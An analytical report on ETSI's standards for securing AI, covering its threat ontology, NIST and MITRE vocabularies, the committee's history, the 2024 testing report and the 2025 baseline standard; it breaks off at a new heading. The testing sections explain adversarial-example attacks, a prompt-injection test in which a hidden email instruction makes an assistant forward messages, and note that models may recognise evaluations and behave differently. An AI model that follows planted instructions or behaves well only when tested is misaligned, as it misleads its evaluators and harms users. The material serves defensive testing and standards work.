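Neither version includes an RDF or OWL file or refers to one published elsewhere. The ontology consists of prose, diagrams and a few sample statements, so anyone who wants to search it with software has to write the statements first. The lack of a file is surprising because the document recommends RDF-style statements, and ETSI already publishes SAREF, its ontology for smart appliances, in a form that software can load. TVRA also comes with a spreadsheet that calculates risk, though it is not presented as an ontology.

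In 2022 the group strongly recommended rewriting TVRA as an ontology and included a clause on SAREF and a related ontology for connected devices. The committee dropped both the recommendation and the clause from the 2025 version.

The clearest sign that the ontology is used is ETSI's own TVRA edition of February 2025, which has an annex on AI that repeats the group's four roles and its division into "do", "learn" and "reveal". It cites the 2022 report because the new specification, TS 104 050, came out a month later. TS 104 050 in turn requires readers to have TVRA.

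There is little evidence of use outside ETSI. The OECD catalogue lists the 2022 report, and the AI Standards Hub, a British website that tracks standards, has an entry for the work. KIOS's *certification and evaluation*, a page from a research centre at the University of Cyprus, lists TS 104 050 among relevant standards. These listings make the documents easier to find, but they don't show that anybody has used them in a threat analysis.

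### NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

NIST published its own vocabulary in the same month as TS 104 050. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, such as a malware scanner, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It is meant to give later standards and guides a common language, and its use is voluntary.

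Vassilev and colleagues give each attack a number. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and it appears under availability, integrity and privacy because an attacker can use it against all three. ETSI's TS 104 050 does not mention prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues also describe defences and their limits, and include a glossary of security terms. Unlike ETSI, they do not cover the use of AI to attack or defend systems.

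ATLAS is a public database of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It grew out of a table of attack methods that Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 with eleven other organisations. The entries follow the course of an attack, from gathering information about the target to doing the damage. They include techniques, defences and case studies, and MITRE publishes the data in machine-readable files.

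| | ETSI's ontology | NIST's taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shared terms and relations for threat analysis | Shared language for standards and guides | Reference on attackers' methods for security teams |
| Role of AI | Target, attacker and defender | Target | Mainly target |
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number for each attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Case studies | No | Examples in the text | Yes |
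| Data files | None mentioned | Numbered index in the document | Yes |

In ETSI's terms, the poisoned scanner is a case of a threat agent corrupting information in an asset. The closest entry in NIST's index is NISTAML.021, "clean-label backdoor", a backdoor planted with correctly labelled examples. ATLAS has a technique for poisoning training data and a case study of suspicious ransomware uploads to a file-scanning website, much like the case in the group's report on data. ATLAS is probably the most useful of the three for somebody who has to protect the scanner soon.

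It is hard to compare how widely people use the three vocabularies, because anyone can download them without telling the publishers. Numbered entries make a vocabulary easier to adopt, since a company can cite a number in a test result or incident report and readers elsewhere can look it up. Security companies already do this with ATLAS. The entries in ETSI's ontology have no numbers, and EN 304 223 has its own list of defined terms.

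ETSI's ontology, NIST's taxonomy and MITRE's ATLAS could complement each other. NIST's numbered list of attacks and MITRE's database of techniques do not show which of a company's assets depend on which others. A company could use ETSI's relations to record those dependencies and take the threats from NIST's or MITRE's entries. The committee did not attempt to combine them in 2025, and TS 104 050 cites neither ATLAS nor NIST's taxonomy, although an earlier edition of the taxonomy had already been published.

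## The group becomes a technical committee, October to December 2023

By early 2023 the group had published five reports, most recently one on hardware, and none set requirements. The EU was negotiating the AI Act, whose draft included cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, and companies would want standards to help them comply. In March the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), a study of the standards that might serve this purpose. Scott Cadzow had a stake in ETSI's work, since his consultancy, Cadzow Communications, had helped found the group. He became chair of its successor nine months after the study was published.

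### How ENISA judged the existing standards

Bezombes and colleagues reasoned that AI is essentially software, so standards for ordinary software also apply to AI if somebody explains how. They considered three especially relevant: ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security, ISO/IEC 27002 on security controls, and ISO 9001 on quality management. The explanation matters because a general standard may advise a company to prevent "data manipulation" without mentioning that this includes poisoning. The company with the mail filter could apply that advice to its customer database and overlook the spammers who report their own advertisements as genuine mail.

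The team also found gaps that guidance alone would not close. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to a company as a whole, so a carmaker could comply with both and still sell a sign reader with a backdoor. The carmaker would have to analyse the sign reader separately, and the team suggested ETSI's TVRA method as one way to do so.

Existing standards also lacked metrics and test procedures suited to machine learning. Every trained model makes some mistakes, so its users need to know its normal error rate before they can recognise an attack. If a filter that usually catches 98% of junk mail starts catching only 90%, somebody may have tampered with it. The team warned that this check works better against mass attacks than against specific ones.

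Another gap was traceability, the ability to follow data and software components back to their origins. The study is slightly inconsistent here. In one chapter the team calls the problem largely unaddressed, but in the conclusions they write that various standards and drafts cover it well, though it is largely unaddressed in practice.

The team thought it was too early to write complete standards for some attacks. Research on evasion and poisoning was still changing quickly, and results were often not comparable. A system that keeps learning from its users was a particularly hard case, because the operator would have to check new data in real time, and researchers were still working out how to do that. No standard adequately described the skills an organisation needs to test, audit or certify the security of AI. The team feared that assessors without those skills could make bad assessments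 and distort the market.

In ENISA's study, Bezombes and colleagues used the group's reports mainly as background reading. They called the group a "pre-standardisation" body, meaning that it prepared requirements for standards that might later be needed. They referred readers to the problem statement and the hardware report for information on conventional attacks, and listed the threat ontology as one of several attempts to define AI.

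In an annex, the team matched 21 ETSI documents and drafts with requirements of the draft AI Act, such as risk management and data governance. The list includes a technical report on self-managing mobile networks but nothing from the group. The team did not explain the omission. Its focus on standards that could become harmonised standards would exclude group reports, but it would also exclude technical reports, and the annex lists many of them.

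Several of the study's eight recommendations matched work the group was doing or might take on. The team called for common terminology, a taxonomy of AI-specific attacks, standards for testing and traceability, and closer links between security and AI committees. One survey had counted more than 250 documents on AI standards, and the team urged the three European organisations to avoid "negative competition". The group had drafts on testing and traceability, and because of the AI Act it was discussing new work on certification. Certifiers need requirements to check products against, and the group had not yet published any.

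### The announcement of 17 October

In October ETSI (2023) announced that the group had suggested closing and moving its work to a new technical committee. The group's second term was due to end in the last quarter of the year. This explains the timing but probably not the decision, since ETSI could have extended the group again.

ETSI said it replaced the group because only a committee could work on Commission requests. It named three laws that might lead to such requests: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act (which ETSI called the "Cybersecurity Resilience Act") and NIS2. The Cyber Resilience Act, then still a proposal, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. NIS2 is a directive on the security of organisations in sectors such as energy and health.

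ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* gives a second reason. Interest in AI was growing, and the members expected the field to need standards for some time. A permanent committee suits such long-term work better than a temporary group.

According to the announcement's headline, the change would help ETSI "to answer the EU AI Act", but the text stated only that the committee would "have the capability" to contribute. To answer the Act, ETSI needed an invitation from the Commission, which had already addressed its draft request under the Act to CEN and CENELEC, as ActuIA reported.

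ETSI had also just changed its rules for European Standards. Until 2023 all of them went through the same approval procedure, whether or not the Commission had requested them. As part of a restructuring that the Commission wanted, ETSI created a separate procedure for documents written at the Commission's request, first in the Directives of 30 June 2023 and then in a revised version dated 1 December. The committee first met three days later, so it has worked under the new rules from the beginning.

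### The first meeting

The committee met on 4 and 5 December 2023 and elected Cadzow as chair. ETSI (2023) reported that the committee adopted 11 work items, formal projects that each lead to a document. Judging by the item numbers, nine continued the group's work and two were new. One new item applied an existing list of basic security measures, the Critical Security Controls, to AI. The other was a directory of AI security organisations and activities around the world.

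Two months later, *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)* (Cadzow, 2024) listed a twelfth item, a comparison of the AI Act's requirements with ETSI's standards. The committee had also written to ENISA, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, and other ETSI committees to propose working together, much as the ENISA study had recommended. The baseline standard began as a further document that Cadzow planned, based on guidelines for secure AI that security agencies in many countries had endorsed. He wanted this document to become the top-level framework for all of ETSI's work on securing AI.

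In December ETSI expected to publish the committee's documents "in the next few months". The reports on traceability and collaborative AI came out in February 2024. But the documents also included what ETSI called the committee's first technical specification, a security framework for the hardware and software on which AI runs. ETSI published it almost two and a half years later as *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). By then the committee had completed several other specifications and a European Standard.

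### What the committee could do that the group could not

The committee's main new power was to send a draft European Standard to the national standards organisations. Under the Directives of December 2023, these organisations have 90 days to consult in their own countries, send comments and vote. European associations that represent interests such as those of consumers and small firms can comment too. A single technical comment is enough for ETSI to disregard the result of the vote. The committee must then discuss the comments. If they call for only minor changes, it can put a revised draft to a second vote, which lasts 60 days. If they call for substantial changes, it must either drop the project or redraft the text and begin the procedure again. A published standard needs a review at least every five years, and the committee cannot withdraw it without another national vote.

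The group's reports never went through this kind of outside check, and they could not become national standards. EN 304 223 became one in Estonia on 31 December 2025, according to the catalogue entry from EVS, the Estonian standards body, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025).

According to ETSI (2025), a central Group on Standardisation Requests coordinates ETSI's handling of all Commission requests, while the technical bodies, including the committee, do all the drafting.

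### The fourth aim

The committee's terms of reference in ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* keep the group's three aims (protecting AI, countering attackers who use it, and using it in defence) and add a fourth, "societal security and safety aspects" of AI. ETSI explained in October 2023 that this meant protecting people at risk, such as those who might be targeted with AI-generated content. The fourth aim partly continued the group's existing work, which included a report on deepfakes published earlier that year.

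Cadzow took "securing" in the committee's name to mean that AI has to be secure, safe, societal and suitable. He deliberately left out ethics. ETSI's guide to writing standards says that a requirement must be unambiguous and testable, among other things, and Cadzow doubted that anyone could write such a requirement on ethics. One of his examples was an AI that runs a milking shed. It might apply human ethics to the cows and refuse to help separate them from their calves, and people have never agreed on whether it would be right to refuse.

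The argument is sound, but it also counts against parts of the fourth aim, because an auditor would find it about as hard to test whether a system is "societal" as whether it is ethical. The committee seems to have accepted this in practice. On its web page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, it offers security safeguards under the first aim but guidance and recommendations under the fourth. ETSI's publicity no longer excludes ethics. In a flyer about the committee, ETSI (2026) describes the fourth aim as ensuring the "safe, ethical deployment" of AI.

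### The same people and texts

Like the group, the committee concentrated on machine learning, at least in the short to medium term. Cadzow was still chair in 2026, and Tieyan Li, who had become a vice chair of the group in 2020, was a vice chair of the committee. The committee also took over the group's texts, including five unfinished reports.

The new numbers do not follow the old ones, so a reader cannot tell from a group report's number which committee document replaced it. Cadzow (2025), in *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, listed most of the committee's documents up to May 2025 but misnumbered the problem statement as TR 102 221 instead of TR 104 221. The table matches each group text to its committee document.

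| Subject | Group document | Committee document | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat ontology | GR SAI 001 (January 2022) | TS 104 050 | March 2025 | Specification |
| Data supply chain | GR SAI 002 (August 2021) | TR 104 048 | January 2025 | Report |
| Security testing | GR SAI 003 (draft) | TR 104 066 | July 2024 | Report |
| Problem statement | GR SAI 004 (December 2020) | TR 104 221 | January 2025 | Report |
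| Survey of defences | GR SAI 005 (March 2021) | TR 104 222 | July 2024 | Report |
| Hardware | GR SAI 006 (March 2022) | None by May 2026 | – | – |
| Explicability and transparency | GR SAI 007 (2023) | TS 104 224 | 2025 | Specification |
| Privacy | GR SAI 008 (draft) | TR 104 225 | April 2024 | Report |
| Computing platform | GR SAI 009 (2023) | TS 104 033 | May 2026 | Specification |
| Traceability | GR SAI 010 (draft) | TR 104 032 | February 2024 | Report |
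| Deepfakes | GR SAI 011 (2023) | TR 104 062 | July 2024 | Report |
| Collaborative AI | GR SAI 012 (draft) | TR 104 031 | February 2024 | Report |
| Proofs of concept | GR SAI 013 (2023) | TR 104 067 | April 2024 | Report |
| AI in telecommunications | Draft | TR 104 051 | June 2025 | Report |

Of these 14 texts, ten became technical reports, three became technical specifications, and none became a European Standard. The group could have published all of them itself as reports or specifications, and it was already drafting a specification on the computing platform when it closed. The change of status therefore made little formal difference to the inherited texts. The committee's new power mattered only for the baseline standard, which was new work.

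The hardware report is the exception in the table. It covers weaknesses in the ordinary and specialised processors that run AI, and ways hardware can prevent the attacks described in the survey of defences. In February 2024 Cadzow included a new edition among the work the committee planned to do "(very) soon". But in May 2026 iTeh Standards' *SAI*, a commercial catalogue, listed 17 committee documents, none about hardware. In June another catalogue, GlobalSpec, still listed the original, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022), as current.

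The report on explicability explains how to design a system that can "show its working" and remain open to examination. An examiner could then discover that a recruitment program rejects applicants because of a personal characteristic. ETSI had planned to republish the text as a report in 2024, but the committee made it a specification.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (2024) mostly covers protecting the ownership of models and checking where they came from, for example with watermarks. It addresses only part of ENISA's concern, which also included the history of the data. The report on collaborative AI covers the security of AI systems that work together.

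ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC (SAI); Privacy aspects of AI/ML systems* (2024) treats privacy as one component of security and describes ways to protect both models and personal data. By May 2025 there was a proposal to turn it into a specification. The specification would cover people's right to have their data erased and how to ensure that nobody can recover the data from the AI system afterwards. That would be far harder than deleting a row from a database, because records leave traces in a trained model.

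The report on proofs of concept sets out a simple framework for several organisations to jointly demonstrate that an idea works. To explain why such demonstrations were necessary, ETSI repeated its view from the problem statement that real attacks were less common, and added that understanding of attack and defence in practice was still limited.

The last of the five unfinished drafts to appear was ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques* (2025), which covers security and privacy problems specific to telephone networks. The oldest draft, the study of security testing, dated from 2019.

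## The report on security testing of AI, July 2024

Work on security testing began at the group's kick-off meeting in October 2019. Martin Schneider of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, led the drafting, and the group expected to approve the text in November 2020, according to slides by ETSI (2020). Of the five documents then in progress, this was the only one planned as a specification rather than a report.

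The group never published its report on security testing, GR SAI 003, which was still a draft when it passed to the committee in December 2023. Two months later, Cadzow planned to finish it as a technical report with another ETSI committee, Methods for Testing and Specification (MTS). It was published as TR 104 066, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), more than three and a half years late, and contains no requirements. In May 2026, iTeh's catalogue, *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC*, showed no revision.

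There is no group edition to compare the report with, so the best comparison is with the plan that ETSI sent to the IETF in December 2019. The plan listed five topics: test methods, ways to judge results, criteria for when testing is enough, the security of test data, and test goals for each security property. The published scope omits the last two. The group had also planned to use its threat ontology as the source of threats to test for, but the 2024 report does not cite the ontology. None of the report's dated references is later than 2021.

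### Why a learned model is hard to test

A tester can check a payroll program by working out the correct pay from the tax rules. But nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, which is why the carmaker used machine learning. Someone testing the carmaker's system therefore lacks a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether the answer to a given input is right. People can label some pictures by hand, but not the millions that a testing tool can generate.

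A wrong answer is also harder to interpret, because every learned model makes some mistakes and, as Bezombes and colleagues noted, it is difficult to know when. A programmer can find and fix the bug that caused a wrong payslip, but an email that the filter misclassifies may be part of its normal error rate, and no line of code contains the mistake.

ETSI says that testers should also examine an AI system's training data, because the system's behaviour comes from it. The report gives no method for this, so a carmaker has to consult the earlier survey of defences for ways to find poisoned pictures.

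ETSI also lists "non-determinism", meaning that a system that keeps learning can later give a different answer to the same input. Test results for such a system can therefore go out of date even if nobody releases a new version. ETSI does not mention that language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers within a minute.

### Methods from ordinary software testing

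In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and watches for failures. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the program and alters them further. ETSI describes a version for neural networks by Odena and Goodfellow, which works roughly like this for pictures:

1. The tool takes a picture and adds random noise, within a limit.
2. It runs the model and records how strongly the neurons respond.
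3. If the response is far enough from all earlier ones, it keeps the picture for further changes.
4. It checks the output for a failure and starts again.

ETSI classes this as "mutation testing", which may confuse software engineers. They normally use the term for introducing small faults into a program to see whether the existing tests catch them. ETSI mutates only the inputs, so the report has no equivalent way to check how good a set of tests is.

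Metamorphic testing works without an oracle by comparing a system's answers with each other. In ETSI's example, a tester may not know the sine of 1 but knows that sin(1) must equal sin(1 + 2π), so a calculator that gives two different values has a fault. For the sign reader, the tester could darken a picture slightly and check that the answer stays the same. The tester has to choose such rules carefully, because mirroring a "turn left" sign should change the answer. A model also passes if it misreads both the original and the darkened picture as the same wrong sign.

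Differential testing uses another system as the reference. The carmaker gives the same pictures to two sign readers and investigates every disagreement. In 2017, Pei and colleagues made the search more efficient for neural networks by using both models' gradients to look for pictures on which the models disagree. ETSI warns that the reference system also makes errors. The method misses any mistake that both models make, a weakness it shares with Cohen's kappa.

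### Attacks as tests

Most of the report is about attacking the model. ETSI compares 20 techniques for making adversarial examples, of which 12 require full knowledge of the model and 8 require none.

L₀, L₂ and L∞ measure the size of a change in different ways. Suppose an attack alters one pixel by 3 brightness levels and another by 4. L₀ counts the altered pixels, which gives 2. L₂ is the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²), or 5. L∞ is the largest single change, 4. A model can do well by one measure and badly by another, so testers should state which measure they used.

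The simplest full-knowledge attack is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the picture, L the loss for the correct label, and ∇ₓL the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each pixel. If ε is 8 brightness levels, the attack brightens or darkens each pixel by 8, whichever increases the loss. It takes one step, whereas projected gradient descent, described with the survey's defences, takes many small ones. ETSI says ε should be small enough for the change to go undetected, but its example is 0.25. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is a quarter of the full brightness range, which most people would notice.

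The Carlini/Wagner attack is slower and finds much smaller changes. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖ + c × f(x′)

where the first term is the size of the change and f falls to zero or below once the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance between the two. The attack has no upper limit on the change, so ETSI says that it always succeeds. The useful result is therefore how large a change it needed. If the change is very large, the picture may no longer show a stop sign at all, and the model's new answer may be right.

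A tester who cannot see inside the model can estimate the gradient from the model's scores. ZOO ("zeroth order optimization") makes one pixel value slightly higher, then slightly lower, and divides the difference between the two scores by the difference in brightness. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a complete gradient takes 6,144 queries. ZOO uses fewer queries per step by working on a few values at a time.

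The boundary attack doesn't need the model's scores. It starts with a change so large that the model gives a wrong answer, then moves back towards the original picture in small steps, keeping only those that leave the answer wrong. Another attack rotates and shifts the picture. A tester who tries 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical ones has only 775 pictures to check.

ETSI's comparison table is unreliable for choosing between the zero-knowledge methods because it conflicts with the report's text. The table gives Square Attack, which changes random square patches, low marks for query efficiency, but the text describes it as highly efficient. The table also ranks ZOO above GenAttack, an evolutionary method, although GenAttack can need fewer queries according to the text. The original papers are a better source for someone who pays for every query.

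Adversarial examples made for one model often work on others, so ETSI concludes that it is worth building a database of them for reuse in tests. This would save effort, but a developer could train a model on those examples, and the model would then pass the tests while remaining vulnerable to new examples. ETSI partly recognises this danger, noting that a system should not be designed to recognise the test examples and treat them differently.

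### Deciding whether a test has failed

When a tester alters a picture to attack a classifier, the picture's original label serves as a kind of oracle, a way to tell whether the output is correct. ETSI defines a perturbation as a "semantically meaningless modification", so a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign, and any other answer is wrong. This check works for small changes to a picture with a known label, which is probably one reason adversarial examples dominate the report.

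For other tests, ETSI suggests statistical oracles, which give a probability instead of a definite verdict. Suppose the sign reader normally misreads 2% of pictures but misreads 7 of 100 taken in fog. If fog made no difference, 7 or more errors would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The tester can be fairly confident that fog is a problem, but can't call any one of the seven errors a bug.

The remaining oracles are substitutes for knowing the right answer. Metamorphic and differential tests supply their own comparisons, as described above. A tester can also look for "not a number", the value many programs return when a calculation breaks down. This check only catches numerical faults, so it would miss a model that confidently misreads a stop sign.

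### Counting neurons

Programmers often measure coverage, the share of their code that the tests have run. A line that no test has reached could contain any fault, so low coverage is a clear warning. Neuron coverage applies this idea to a neural network by counting the neurons that the tests have activated above a threshold. The table shows an example with four neurons, three test pictures and a threshold of 0.5.

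| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Picture B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Picture C | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Neurons 1, 2 and 4 each exceed 0.5 for at least one picture, so coverage is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The tester would then look for a picture that activates neuron 3.

ETSI's formula instead counts a neuron only if it exceeds the threshold for *all* the test pictures. Only neuron 4 does, so coverage is 25%. With picture A alone, it would have been 50%. Adding test pictures can never raise coverage under this formula and will often lower it, so the formula is useless as a measure of progress. ETSI attributes the definition to Pei and colleagues. ETSI's formulas for the related measures correctly require only one suitable input.

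One of these measures, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of values that each neuron produced in training into k equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If each neuron ranged from 0 to 1 and k is 4, neuron 1 reaches three sections (with 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9) and the other three neurons reach two each, so the tests cover 9 of 16 sections, or 56%. Other measures count values outside the training range, or the neurons that are most active in each layer.

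ETSI also describes "surprise", which compares a test picture with the training data. In one version, the tester measures how far the network's response to the test picture is from its response to the nearest training picture of the same class. The tester then divides that distance by the distance from that training picture to the nearest one of another class. With distances of 3 and 6, the surprise is 0.5. A higher value suggests that the picture is close to the border between two classes, where errors are more likely.

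### Does coverage find faults?

High coverage is weak evidence that a model is secure. ETSI warns against relying on coverage alone and cites a 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues, whose title reports "limited correlation" between coverage and robustness. Training a model on adversarial examples found using coverage does not necessarily make it more robust.

In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested more directly whether coverage helps to find faults. They modified existing attacks to reward activating a wider range of neurons. The resulting tests found fewer defects, and the pictures looked less natural.

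The analogy with code is misleading because a line of code usually does something identifiable, while a neuron contributes to many answers. A network may activate almost the same neurons when it reads a stop sign correctly as when it misreads a slightly altered one. ETSI makes the related point that the sections in k-multisection coverage have no meaning of their own. In ordinary testing, a programmer would divide inputs into meaningful groups, such as employees above and below a tax threshold.

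ETSI therefore recommends ending the tests when the model reaches a robustness target set in advance. One measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. If an input change of size d can move each class score by at most 5 × d, the gap between two classes can shrink by at most 10 × d. So if "stop" leads the next class by 0.6, no input change smaller than 0.06 can overturn the answer. But calculating the constant may take too much computation for a large network.

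CLEVER, another measure, estimates the smallest change to a given picture that would alter the model's answer. Because the estimate is based on samples, a smaller harmful change may exist. Only certified robustness methods, discussed with the survey of defences, offer a guarantee.

ETSI supplied several of the robustness metrics that Bezombes and colleagues had found missing from existing standards, but it set no target values for them. So two carmakers could follow the same advice, choose very different targets and both report that testing was complete.

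### What a pass means

In ETSI's report, a test case passes when it has not detected a vulnerability, so a pass depends on both the test and the model. If a carmaker attacks its road-sign recognition model with the fast gradient sign method and finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the attack, which takes only a single step, may have been too weak. The report's references include a 2018 paper by Uesato and colleagues on the dangers of evaluating models against weak attacks.

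Running more tests gives only limited assurance. If a mail filter handles 1,000 randomly chosen messages correctly, the tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar mail is below 0.3%. At 100,000 messages a day, that allows up to 300 errors. More importantly, an attacker doesn't choose messages at random, and even a million ordinary messages may not include a backdoor's trigger.

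Nearly all the report's attacks are also evasion attacks. A sign-reading model could resist all 20 techniques and still have a backdoor, leak its training images or be easy to copy. A test certificate is useful only if it states the attacks, the attacker's knowledge, the number of queries and the version of the model. Even then, it doesn't show whether the model would resist attacks that weren't tested.

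### Language models and agents

The report mentions neither language models nor agents, which are models that act through other software. Most of the attacks in the report assume that the tester can change an input by a tiny amount. A tester can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't change a word by such a small amount. Researchers have adapted gradient searches to text, but the report doesn't explain how.

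The older methods are more useful here. For the assistant that summarises an inbox, a tester can check for prompt injection with a metamorphic rule that adding a hidden instruction to an email must not change what the assistant does. The tester runs the assistant on a mailbox with and without the instruction and compares its actions. If the assistant forwards messages only when the instruction is present, it fails the test. The tester doesn't have to define a perfect summary to make this comparison.

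Statistical oracles are also useful because the answers vary from one attempt to the next. If an injection works 2% of the time, a single attempt will probably miss it, but 100 attempts have an 87% chance of exposing it. An attacker who can send thousands of emails will probably succeed even if the tester saw no failure.

Evaluators in 2025 and 2026 have generally worked more like this than like ETSI's comparison table, and have made little use of neuron coverage. They give an agent a simulated mailbox or computer, plant a secret or a malicious instruction, and check what the agent does. Human experts and other language models write the attacks and revise the ones that fail. A language model often judges written answers, which makes it another substitute oracle, and it can itself make mistakes.

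ETSI's scope is another obstacle, because it covers the machine-learning component but not its integration with the rest of the system. A language model that follows a hidden instruction may only write a strange sentence, but it can do damage if the surrounding software lets it read private messages and send email. The company therefore has to test the whole assistant with its actual permissions.

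In its note about systems that recognise a test, ETSI had in mind a system designed to cheat. The note has become more relevant because researchers have since found that language models can sometimes tell an evaluation from real use, although nobody designed them to. So an agent that behaves well in an obviously artificial mailbox may behave differently in a real one.

A broader ETSI report, TR 103 910, covers metrics for correctness, robustness, bias and security in machine-learning systems, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. The MTS committee also has a working group on AI, which ETSI describes as developing methods for testing and certification throughout a system's life. ISO and IEC were planning a specification on testing AI systems, according to a 2024 overview by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. Developers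 would soon need such methods, because the 2025 baseline from ETSI's committee on securing AI required testing before release.

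## The baseline requirements of 2025: from technical specification to European Standard

The committee built its baseline standard on British texts. In November 2023 the NCSC and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), which also published the guidelines, says they are mainly for companies whose AI systems rely on a hosted model or an external API (a connection through which one program uses another). In 2024 the British government consulted internationally on a code of practice for AI security.

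ETSI (2025) published the specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and the European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. In a notice on the British news site Wired-Gov, the trade association techUK named the guidelines and the code as the standard's two main foundations and expected the British government to update its code to match the standard.

The standard still refers to the British code in one sentence, where ETSI explains that it created the category of end-users because "the voluntary Code" places expectations on developers and others to protect them. ETSI does not name the code, and the only one in the standard's reference list is a G7 code of conduct from 2023, so a reader who does not know the British document could easily misunderstand the sentence.

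### The vote and the changes

On 8 September 2025, the committee submitted the specification as a draft European Standard to the national standards organisations, which had until 8 December to comment and vote. ETSI adopted the standard on the closing day and published it the same month. Under the rules described earlier, a single technical comment would have sent the draft back to the committee for discussion, so the organisations probably made none.

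The national organisations then had until 31 March 2026 to announce the standard and until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards. Slovenia adopted it within a week of Estonia. According to the catalogue entry for ETSI's standard, the Slovenian enquiry ended on 30 November and publication followed on 6 January 2026.

The 14 provisions under the first two principles are word for word the same in the specification and the standard. The committee made its most important change in the references. ETSI distinguishes normative references, which a user needs to apply a document, from informative ones, which only help with understanding. Some of the specification's 21 normative references are very odd choices. Read literally, nobody could apply the specification without a beta version of OpenAI's internal safety policy, a software toolkit from the chip company Nvidia,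 and both the second draft and the final version of NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

In the European Standard, all 21 references are informative and none are normative, so the standard is self-contained and nobody outside ETSI can alter its requirements by revising another document. But this also leaves some requirements undefined. For instance, developers and operators "shall" follow secure processes for their software supply chain, but ETSI does not specify which processes count, so an auditor has to decide whether a company's own process is good enough.

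The other changes are small. The committee renamed the clause on stakeholder groups from "Audience" to "Stakeholders", which fits better because the groups have duties. It moved the description of the five phases from the scope to the introduction, and it added a reference to TS 104 216, a specification for checking whether a system meets the provisions.

The national vote left some obvious slips from the specification in the text. One is the reference to "the voluntary Code". Another is in the definition of "affected entities", a term meant to cover people and technologies that an AI system affects without their using it. ETSI defines them as those that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. A job applicant whom a recruitment program rejects is directly affected but never uses the program, so he is neither an end-user nor an affected entity. The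 vote was the committee's main new power, but here it seems to have added authority to the text without much scrutiny.

### Phases, principles and provisions

ETSI divides the life of an AI system into five phases and assigns 13 principles to them. Each principle has two to nine numbered provisions. The table shows the number of provisions by verb, with the principles' titles shortened.

| Phase | Principle | Only "shall" | Both verbs | Only "should" |
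|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 | 0 |
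| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **45** | **4** | **23** |

The European Standard contains 72 provisions. ETSI (2025) gave the same figure when it announced the specification in April 2025, but called the items "trackable principles". The matching figures suggest that the committee neither added nor dropped a provision when it turned the specification into a European Standard. The word "trackable" is too strong, because only 49 of the 72 contain a requirement, and a company can ignore the other 23 and still conform.

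The recommendations are concentrated in the principles on testing and monitoring, the activities most likely to reveal an attack. They make up four of the six provisions on testing and three of the four on monitoring, while all six provisions on the supply chain are requirements. Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions, so the standard has much less on what happens once a system is in use.

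ETSI divides stakeholders into five groups. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system. *System operators* deploy it and keep it running. *Data custodians* control who may use the data and keep it accurate. *End-users* are the employees and consumers who use the system. The fifth group is *affected entities*. One organisation can belong to several groups. ETSI says it will indicate who is mainly responsible for each principle, but it doesn't do so for principle 10, on communication, although that principle's individual provisions name the responsible groups.

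The one requirement for end-users, which they share with the other groups, is that they "shall" protect sensitive data, such as training data, against unauthorised access. This is reasonable for an employee with access to such data but makes little sense for a consumer, and ETSI said it created the end-user group to inform and protect its members.

### A shop's chatbot on somebody else's model

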